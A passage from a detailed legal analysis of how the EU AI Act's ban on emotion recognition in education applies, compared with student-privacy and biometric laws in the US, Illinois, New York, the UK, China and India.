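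The ban applies to selling a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so a vendor can break the law by selling emotion recognition to a school, and the school by switching it on. For sales, a footnote in the guidelines refers to technology capable of inferring emotions. This suggests a vendor could not defend itself by saying the school had left the function off, which was roughly Nanjing University's defence of its own equipment.

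The European Commission distinguishes between identifying an emotion, by matching a face to a pre-programmed pattern, and inferring one, for instance with a model that has learned from examples. It treats both as banned. The Hanoi classifier learned from labelled pictures of pupils, so under EU law it would count as inferring emotions.

Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, sadness, shame and contempt, and the European Commission says that the list is not complete. Calling the result an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, or merely detecting an expression. Software may report that a student is smiling, but not that she is happy. A school that used software to count smiles in order to find out who was unhappy would probably still break the law, because the ban covers expressions once someone uses them to identify emotions.

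**Biometric data.** Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from such data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On this reading, the ban allows software to infer a student's mood from the words she writes, or her boredom from her wrong answers, but not from her typing rhythm. The Moodle trial in Ecuador would have broken EU law with its analysis of faces and voices but not with its analysis of forum posts.

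The AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's requirement of unique identification, so facial emotion recognition can fall under the ban without identifying anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum points out, however, that Recital 14 of the AI Act says its concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If a court took this to mean that the software must be able to identify people, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. That seems unlikely, because lawmakers left the requirement out of the definition and a recital cannot override an article. It would also have the strange result that a school could monitor every student's mood as long as its software could not identify them.

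The ban covers public and private education institutions at every level, from nursery to vocational training, both online and in person. It also protects applicants. Under the guidelines, whether the ban applies depends on whether the institution requires the software, as two examples in the table show.

| Use of AI, as described in the guidelines | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention with an emotion recognition system | Yes |
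| A university tracks where students look during an online exam, to detect cheating | No |
| The same exam software also detects anxiety | Yes |
| A university detects students talking to each other during an online lecture | No |
| Someone learns a language with an emotion-reading app outside any institution | No |
| A school requires students to use that app | Yes |
| Trainee actors or teachers practise a role-play with emotion recognition | No, if the results cannot affect their assessment or certificate |
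| A university uses emotion recognition in admission tests | Yes |

The exception for **medical or safety reasons** is narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU standards, and excludes monitoring of general wellbeing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, safety means protecting life and health, not property, and the school may not use the data for anything else. Kupiec adds that the school would have to prove that no less intrusive method would work. An approved device that helps a therapist understand an autistic child might qualify, but a dashboard showing how a class feels would not.

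Even then, the GDPR continues to apply, and the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, which brings further obligations.

### Whether attention is an emotion

Many systems sold to schools measure attention, which few people would call an emotion and which Recital 18 does not list. The example in the guidelines is a school that uses "an emotion recognition AI system" to infer interest and attention. This could mean that attention counts as an emotion, or only that a school may not use emotion recognition to measure it.

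Official summaries differ on how far the ban covers monitoring attention. *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, published on EPALE, the European Commission's platform for adult learning, describes the ban as covering assessment of attention and motivation "through the recognition of emotions". *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, is broader and simply gives the example of an AI system "that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers".

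The most workable test is whether the software's output makes a claim about a student's mind. Labels such as "bored", "interested" or "disengaged" do, while a report that 88 heads are up or that a student is looking to the left only describes a movement. Nanjing University's heads-up rate might therefore be legal in the EU as long as it remained a count, whereas the Hanoi system's "disengaged" label, which it calculates from emotion scores, would be banned. Software that detects sleeping students would probably be legal too, because fatigue is a physical state.

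"Attentive" falls between the two. Given the German regulator's example, a school would be unwise to assume it is allowed to score students' attention from their faces. A headcount that falls outside the AI Act still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR if it concerns identifiable students.

### Whether the ban covers intentions

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) and Recital 44 mention only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, although it reports that the Dutch data-protection authority includes them. The European Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur also include them. Kupiec does too, and writes that the ban explicitly covers intentions, but the text he quotes names only emotions.

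The wording favours the narrower reading. Lawmakers wrote "emotions or intentions" in one article and "emotions" in another, presumably on purpose, and courts generally interpret rules with heavy penalties narrowly. The Commission argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Court of Justice has not decided the point. Schools would be safer following the regulators' reading, because regulators decide which cases to bring.

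The dispute hardly affects classroom software that reports boredom or sadness, which are emotions on either reading. It matters more for exam software that predicts cheating. Kupiec would apply the ban to an output such as "likely intent to glance off-screen". The Commission allows eye tracking in exams on the grounds that it does not infer emotions, but this is hard to reconcile with its view that the ban also covers intentions.

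### Encrypted and local systems under the ban

Suppose a school in the EU uses homomorphic encryption, so that the vendor's server computes "bored, 0.7" without decrypting the image of the student's face. The ban still applies, because the system has inferred an emotion from her face, in a school, for a purpose that is neither medical nor related to safety. It would also apply if the classifier ran on her laptop and deleted every frame. Whether the ban applies depends on what the system infers, from what data, where and why, not on how it protects the data.

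The ban on selling applies to the system, whatever data the vendor can read. It would therefore still apply if encrypted faces were not personal data for the vendor under the SRB ruling, and the vendor argued that it processed no biometric data and so ran no emotion recognition system. The school, which holds the key, would be using a banned system in any case.

Reporting only class totals probably does not help either. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the definition of emotion recognition seems to cover individuals, not groups, which might exempt a microphone that measures how noisy a room is. The Hanoi system, however, infers each student's emotions to produce its class label.

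Whether the ban applies can depend on who sees the results. The guidelines allow call-centre staff to train with emotion recognition if the results never reach the managers who assess the staff, and the role-play example in the table follows the same logic. Kupiec generalises from this and argues that the ban applies only if the results can affect the student's legal or factual situation. On his view, a laptop program that shows the readings only to the student might be legal.

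The guidelines are stricter than that, because they ban an emotion-reading language app whenever a school requires it, no matter who sees the output. A school that wanted to use the student-only design would therefore have to make it truly optional, and would still be relying on Kupiec's argument rather than an example from the Commission. The ban does not apply when a student installs such a program without her school's involvement.

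Researchers have somewhat more room, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university laboratory could therefore still study emotion recognition with volunteers, but a vendor piloting its product during ordinary school lessons could not assume it was exempt.

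### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and enforcement is highly fragmented.

Many of the companies and schools concerned face less risk than those figures suggest. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a vendor with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 700,000 euros. Each country also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, which include most state schools. No fine under the emotion ban seems to have become public by early December 2026. It is hard to tell whether this is because schools comply or because few authorities have looked.

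The ban on emotion recognition in schools appears to be unchanged by the 2026 amendments to the Act. The European Parliament gave its final approval in June to changes that postponed some of the Act's obligations, according to its *AI Act* (2026), and the changes took effect in July. The additions to Article 5 ban AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, and have applied since 2 December.

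The AI Act's new ban on realistic intimate images shows how lawmakers write a rule when they want consent to matter. It covers images made without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Article 5(1)(f) does not mention consent, so a school could not lawfully switch on the emotion classifier even if every parent in the class signed a form.

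### The proposed exception for biometric verification

The part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation, and the text could change until the member states and the European Parliament agree. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

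A proposed exception to Article 9 may sound like an endorsement of on-device processing. It would cover biometric data needed to confirm a person's identity, if the data or the means of checking them are "under the sole control of the data subject". *Changes to GDPR Article 9* (Tsuiman, 2025), a letter from the identity-checking company Veriff to the Estonian justice ministry, quotes this wording. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* connects the exception to the EU's planned digital identity wallets. A typical case would be a student who logs in to a school website by looking at her own phone, which stores her facial template and never sends it to the school.

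An earlier draft of the proposal by the member states allowed such checks only where necessary and proportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. White reports that the position agreed in October also adds safeguards. An official opinion welcomes the exception but recommends less intrusive methods where these are reasonable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

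The exception would not cover emotion recognition, because a student's mood does not confirm who she is. If the phone that logs her in also scores her face for boredom, the scoring is a separate use of her data and needs its own justification. She would rarely have sole control over the scoring, since a school that installs the software usually wants the results or manages the laptop. Even if the exception applied, it would lift only the restriction in Article 9, which often does not apply to emotion readings, and the school would still need a lawful ground under Article 6.

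Other proposals in the same package are more relevant to emotion recognition. One would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems, under certain conditions. KIberblick reports that the member states also want the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. A vendor could cite these rules to justify training a classifier on students' faces. A school still couldn't use the classifier to read students' emotions, because the ban is in the AI Act and these proposals would amend the GDPR.

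## How the law outside the EU treats emotional data about minors

The United States, the United Kingdom, China and India do not appear to have national bans on emotion recognition in schools like the EU's. A school in one of these countries that wants software to label a pupil "bored" has to comply with laws on student records, children's data and biometrics, most of which lawmakers wrote with other technology in mind. Its duties depend on whether the legal definition of biometric data covers facial data used to detect emotion rather than identity, whose permission the school needs, and whether the law treats encrypted or locally processed data differently.

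### Student records in the United States

The main US federal law on student data is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which applies to schools that receive federal education money. *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines a "biometric record" as a record of measurable characteristics that "can be used for automated recognition of an individual", such as fingerprints or facial characteristics. The list of 128 numbers that Ainebyona and colleagues compute for each face would probably count, but the label "bored, 0.7" would not, because nobody could use it to pick one child out of a class.

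FERPA protects any record that directly relates to a student and that the school, or a company acting for it, maintains. A database row with a student's identifier, an emotion and a time meets both conditions, no matter how the software produced it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that schools must let parents see such records and, with several exceptions, may not release them without the parents' written consent. These rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or starts college.

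FERPA regulates access and release, not collection, so a school does not need anyone's permission under FERPA to switch on the camera. It can usually send the data to a vendor without permission too, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) allows it to treat a contractor as a "school official". According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Are there any limitations as to what education records may be disclosed*, the contractor must do work that the school would otherwise give to employees, be under the school's direct control in how it uses the records, and follow FERPA's limits on using and passing on the data.

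The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends FERPA's school official exception as sound if schools apply it properly, and compares the vendor to the company that runs a bank's website. Clarke (2026), writing about adaptive learning software, counts the exception among FERPA's structural deficiencies. Much depends on what direct control means in practice. A school can control a vendor that stores attendance records because school staff understand those records, but it has much less control over a classifier if nobody at the school can explain why it labeled a child as bored.

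Under FERPA, notes that a teacher keeps as a private memory aid are also not education records, provided that nobody else sees them except a temporary substitute. Emotion readings on a vendor's server would not qualify for this exception.

Encryption changes little under FERPA. The law defines disclosure as permitting access to identifiable information, so a vendor that receives only encrypted faces has arguably received no disclosure, but the school could have shared the data with it anyway. Local processing matters more, because a reading that appears only on the student's own screen and that the school never keeps is not an education record. A reading that the teacher's dashboard shows for a second and then erases may not be one either, because in Owasso v. Falvo (2002), a case about pupils marking each other's work, the Supreme Court suggested that schools "maintain" records when they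 keep them in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent database. Parents would then have nothing to inspect, even though the teacher had seen the reading.

### Online services for children under 13

A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies to companies that run websites or online services for children under 13, or that know they are collecting such children's data. These companies must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting the data. COPPA clearly covers a homework app that reads these children's emotions through the webcam, but it applies less clearly to a camera on a classroom wall, because it concerns information that companies collect online from a child.

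The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulations under this law. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The Commission had proposed to add biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information, including "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". This wording might well have covered emotion scores, which are derived from faces. Many commenters called the phrase vague or too broad, and some warned that it would hold back educational technology. The Commission dropped the phrase because it might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific person.

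The final text covers identifiers that "can be used" for automated recognition, such as facial templates. Companies had asked for "is used", but the Commission refused, partly because the narrower wording might encourage companies to collect sensitive data and keep it for later. An emotion classifier's intermediate measurements may therefore count even if the classifier never identifies anyone. BBB National Programs' *The New Face of Privacy* reports that as few as 20 to 30 facial landmarks can be enough to identify a person, so an app that stores the positions of a child's eyebrows and mouth could hold biometric identifiers even if its developer never intended to collect them.

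The eCFR's *Definitions* list any video containing a child's image as personal information, so an app that uploads webcam footage of a child needs parental consent whatever it does with the footage. The list also covers information about a child that a company collects from her online and combines with an identifier, such as her e-mail address. Whether this includes inferences is less certain. The Federal Trade Commission excluded only inferences that companies draw from sources other than the child. An emotion score calculated from her own face and filed under her account is probably covered, though the Commission did not say so directly.

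The Commission also considered letting schools give consent in place of parents, but left this out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to FERPA. The Commission still applies its older guidance, under which a school can authorise a vendor on the parents' behalf if the vendor uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. COPPA stops applying when a child turns 13, so in many seventh-grade classrooms it protects only some of the children. Hurkadli and Stewart argue more generally in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that policy has not kept up with classroom surveillance.

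The Commission asked whether to exempt biometric data that a company promptly deletes. Some companies supported an exemption, for example for checking users' ages. Opponents replied that outsiders could hardly verify the deletion, and a coalition of state attorneys general argued that even data held briefly are open to attack and misuse. The Commission sided with the opponents and made an exception only for certain recordings of children's voices. Encryption helps a company meet the rule's separate duty to keep data secure, but does not replace consent.

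The Commission did not decide whether the law covers on-device processing. In a discussion of avatars, some commenters argued that a photograph processed only on the child's device is never collected online and so falls outside the law, but the Commission decided the avatar question on other grounds. The argument is good for an app that sends nothing back, but it does not apply to one that sends a result such as "bored, 0.7" with the child's login.

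### Illinois and its exemptions

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lets individuals sue private bodies that obtain their biometric identifiers without written permission. For a minor, a legally authorised representative, usually a parent, gives that permission. The act's definition of "biometric identifier" includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" and, unlike its definition of "biometric information", does not mention identifying anyone. It is disputed whether the act covers software that measures a face only to judge its expression.

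In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), six job applicants claimed that video interview software collected their facial geometry through "facial expression and screening technology". The software allegedly assessed applicants' personality and emotional intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois declined to dismiss the claim. It rejected the argument that these scans were not biometric identifiers, because the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) explicitly lists scans of face geometry. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether HireVue had broken the law. Another federal judge reached a similar result on cameras that track truck drivers' behaviour, according to Mealey's *Class BIPA Case Over Truck Driver Monitoring Products Survives Dismissal Motion* (2024).

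Other courts have read the act more narrowly. According to the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, a court held in a 2024 case involving X Corp. that scanning face geometry means making a template of a person's distinct facial measurements. In the same year, in Zellmer v. Meta, a federal appeals court held that the act does not cover numbers derived from a face if they cannot identify anyone. On that view, the act would not cover an emotion classifier unless its measurements could also serve as a faceprint.

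The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act still covers encrypted data, because it applies to biometric information "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". Encryption helps only with the act's separate duty of reasonable security. On-device processing might make more difference. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over face and fingerprint login, holding that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, which stayed on users' own devices and under their control. A vendor could make the same argument for a classifier that runs on a student's own laptop. The argument would be weaker if the school managed the laptop or the app reported the results.

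The possible penalties in Illinois have fallen. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. At 1,000 dollars for each negligent violation, a vendor that took 2,700 readings of one student in a lesson could in theory have owed 2.7 million dollars. Under an August 2024 amendment, a person can recover at most once for repeated collection by the same method, so the figure would be 1,000 dollars, or 5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

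Most schoolchildren cannot sue their school under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, because the act exempts government bodies, including public schools. It also exempts contractors "when working for" those bodies. The Illinois Appellate Court recently narrowed the contractor exemption in Thomas v. Cornerstone Services. According to LexBlog, a government contract does not give a company blanket immunity. A vendor that runs emotion recognition for a public school would probably still be exempt for that work, but not when it sells the same product to a private school.

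Illinois's broad definition does not bind public school districts, which fall under a narrower statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Student biometric information* requires written permission from the person with legal custody of the student, or from the student at 18, but it covers only information collected through "an identification process". A camera that scores moods by seat position has no such process, so the statute does not cover it.

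A bill to tighten the Illinois school law has passed the state Senate. According to Senator Karina Villa's *Villa measure to protect students' biometric data passes Senate*, it would forbid districts to use biometric systems except for legitimate instructional purposes. Vendors of emotion recognition would say their product is for instruction. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning education*, also keeps the reference to an identification process, so the bill might not cover such a product at all.

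### New York's ban

On 27 September 2023, New York's education commissioner banned schools in the state from buying or using facial recognition. The order followed a dispute over security cameras in the Lockport school district and a 2020 state law that had suspended such systems until officials could study them. It let districts decide whether to use other biometric identification, such as fingerprint readers, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

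New York's 2020 law defines facial recognition as a tool that helps to identify or verify a person by analysing patterns in the face. Software that labels a face "sad" without identifying the person falls outside this definition. The order forbids schools to use students' faces to identify them, whereas the EU forbids schools to use them to infer emotions. A system like Ainebyona's, which does both, would be unlawful in New York because it identifies students to record attendance. A school could probably make it lawful by removing the names, even if it still recorded emotions.

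Neither parental consent nor encryption lifts New York's ban. Another state law, Education Law 2-d, requires contractors to encrypt identifiable student data they receive from schools, so a vendor of emotion recognition would have to use encryption anyway.

### Parents' rights and emotion analysis in the United Kingdom

Since September 2013, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 has given families in England and Wales unusually strong rights over biometric recognition in schools. Before using it on a pupil under 18, a school must notify the parents and get written consent from at least one of them. The school may not proceed if another parent objects in writing, or if the child refuses, even when the parents consent. In either case, it must offer a reasonable alternative.

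The act defines biometric information as information that can identify a person and that the school obtained or recorded with the intention of using it in a biometric recognition system. Measurements from an emotion classifier that never tries to recognise anyone don't meet the second condition, even if they could identify a child. Under this act, an English pupil could therefore veto a face-scanning lunch till but not a camera that scored her mood. COPPA's "can be used" test does not require any such intention.

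The UK GDPR covers the mood scores, usually as ordinary personal data, and gives schools much the same duties as the EU version. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban, so a school that met these duties could lawfully use the software.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, doubts that many organisations could meet the legal requirements. In October 2022 it warned organisations to assess the risks before using emotion analysis and said it would investigate those that failed to act responsibly, but it did not ban the technology. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO's detailed guidance on biometrics, published in February 2024, deals mainly with systems that identify people, so it gives schools little specific help with emotion analysis. The ICO's 2025 strategy on AI and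 biometrics again described emotion analysis as an emerging risk.

UK law treats encryption much as EU law does, and the 2012 act has no exception for encrypted or locally stored templates.

### Age as the dividing line in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. A 12-year-old's mood score is therefore sensitive whether or not it counts as biometric. To process it, a school needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity, strict protective measures and a parent's consent.

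From 14, pupils can consent for themselves, and whether their emotional data are sensitive again depends on the law's definition. The law lists biometric data as sensitive without defining them in detail. It also covers other information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, which might include months of recorded moods. Officials may interpret biometric data broadly. An article on the Nanjing University dispute by the national platform for refuting education rumours gave micro-expression analysis, alongside face comparison, as an example of biometric recognition, but the article was meant to reassure the public and was not a legal ruling. The Nanjing students were mostly adults, so the rule for under-14s did not protect them.

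More detailed rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. They apply to technology that uses the face to identify individuals, so they do not cover a classifier that only infers feelings. Where they apply, a school that relies on consent must obtain it specifically for the use of face data, and a parent must agree for a child under 14. The rules also prohibit making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method is available, according to the national platform.

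These are the only rules compared here that make local storage the default. Face data must normally stay inside the recognition device, and an organisation may not send them over the internet unless the person separately agrees or another law allows it. A school that follows this rule still has to justify the system and obtain consent. The rule also does not stop a device from sending out attendance marks or mood scores, because it covers only the face data themselves. The 2021 law lists encryption among several security measures that organisations should take.

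### India's ban on monitoring and its exemption for schools

India's 2019 draft data protection bill had the same gap as many American laws. The Bastion pointed out that it gave special protection to biometric data only if the data could uniquely identify a person, while emotion recognition tracks feelings without necessarily identifying anyone. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 dropped special categories and covers all digital personal data, so it no longer matters whether data count as biometric.

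On paper, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives children the broadest protection outside the EU. It defines a child as anyone under 18, requires organisations to get verifiable parental consent before processing a child's data, and bars them from "tracking or behavioural monitoring" of children. Software that scores a pupil's boredom every second seems to be a plain example of such monitoring, even if it doesn't identify the pupil.

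The rules that the government issued in November 2025 exempt educational institutions from both the ban on monitoring and the requirement of verifiable parental consent, as long as the monitoring serves their educational activities or the safety of enrolled children. A school could easily describe attention scores as part of its educational activities. It would still need a lawful ground under the act's general provisions, and could not process data in a way likely to harm a child's well-being. Critics of emotion recognition would probably have to rely on that last duty, which nobody has yet tested on a classroom camera.

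The exemption covers the institution, so a company that sells an emotion-reading app directly to children could not rely on it. Under the timetable set in 2025, the duties concerning children and the exemptions from them do not take effect until May 2027.

The rules list encryption among the security measures that organisations should use. The maximum fine for inadequate security is 2.5 billion rupees, compared with 2 billion for breaking the rules on children's data. A school with excellent encryption would avoid the larger penalty but could still face the smaller one if it monitored pupils for a purpose outside the exemption.

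### The same camera under different laws

The table compares the main rules for software that reads emotions from a face without trying to identify anyone.

| Law | Does it cover the emotion data? | Whose permission? | What do encryption and local processing change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FERPA | Yes, if the school keeps them in a student's record | Nobody's to collect them; a parent's to release them, with exceptions | Encryption changes little; there is no record if the school keeps nothing |
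| US: COPPA, under 13 | Usually, if an online service collects video or named readings | A parent's, or in some cases the school's | No exception for encryption or prompt deletion; an app that sends nothing may fall outside |
| Illinois biometric act, private bodies | Disputed | The student's or a parent's, in writing | Encryption counts only as security; data that stay on the student's device may fall outside |
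| Illinois School Code, public districts | Probably not | The legal custodian's, or the student's at 18 | Neither replaces permission where the code applies |
| New York school ban | No | Permission cannot lift the ban | Nothing |
| UK: Protection of Freedoms Act | No | At least one parent's, with no objection from another parent or the child | Neither replaces consent |
| UK GDPR | Yes, as ordinary personal data | Depends on the lawful ground | Encryption counts as security |
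| China | Yes, as sensitive data under 14; less clear from 14 | A parent's under 14; the student's from 14 | Encryption counts as security; face data used for recognition must normally stay in the device |
| India, from May 2027 | Yes | A parent's, but schools are exempt from verifying it | Encryption counts as security and does not lift the monitoring ban |

The permission column gives each law's general rule, even if the law probably does not cover emotion data. For instance, a pupil in England can veto facial recognition, but not the use of software to infer her mood.

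Several of these laws regulate a camera that takes attendance more strictly than one that scores feelings, although the second reveals more about a child's inner life. In Illinois, a public school needs written permission to use software that recognises a student at the door, but probably not to use software that records that the student in seat 14 looked miserable, even though the teacher knows who sits there.

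When Illinois lawmakers passed the state's biometric act in 2008, they were concerned about identity theft. They explained that people can change a compromised social security number but not a face or a fingerprint, so a stolen facial template could expose someone to identity theft for life. A stolen mood score can embarrass a student, but a thief can't use it to impersonate her. Laws with this purpose concentrate on identification and offer much less to a student who objects to her own school knowing how she feels.

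Businesses have argued for keeping the definitions narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* summarises comments that companies, researchers and campaigners sent to the White House in response to a 2021 request. Many companies said software that only detects or describes a face carries less risk "when not employed against known individuals". They worried that a broad definition would burden harmless tools such as camera autofocus and people counters. Campaigners and academics replied that emotion inference is unreliable and can discriminate even when it identifies nobody.

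The companies' argument is somewhat persuasive for a shop full of strangers, but the individuals in a school are nearly always known. A law could protect pupils without restricting autofocus by regulating software that infers emotions, whether or not it identifies people.

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) compares two bills in the U.S. Congress. One, on housing, defines facial recognition to include systems that "infer emotion", while the other covers only identity checks. The housing bill would not apply to schools, but it shows that a few extra words in a definition would be enough to include emotion recognition.

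A broader definition would not help students whose schools are exempt from the law. Illinois's biometric act might cover emotion recognition, but it does not apply to public schools. India's ban on monitoring children covers emotion recognition but exempts schools that monitor them for educational purposes.
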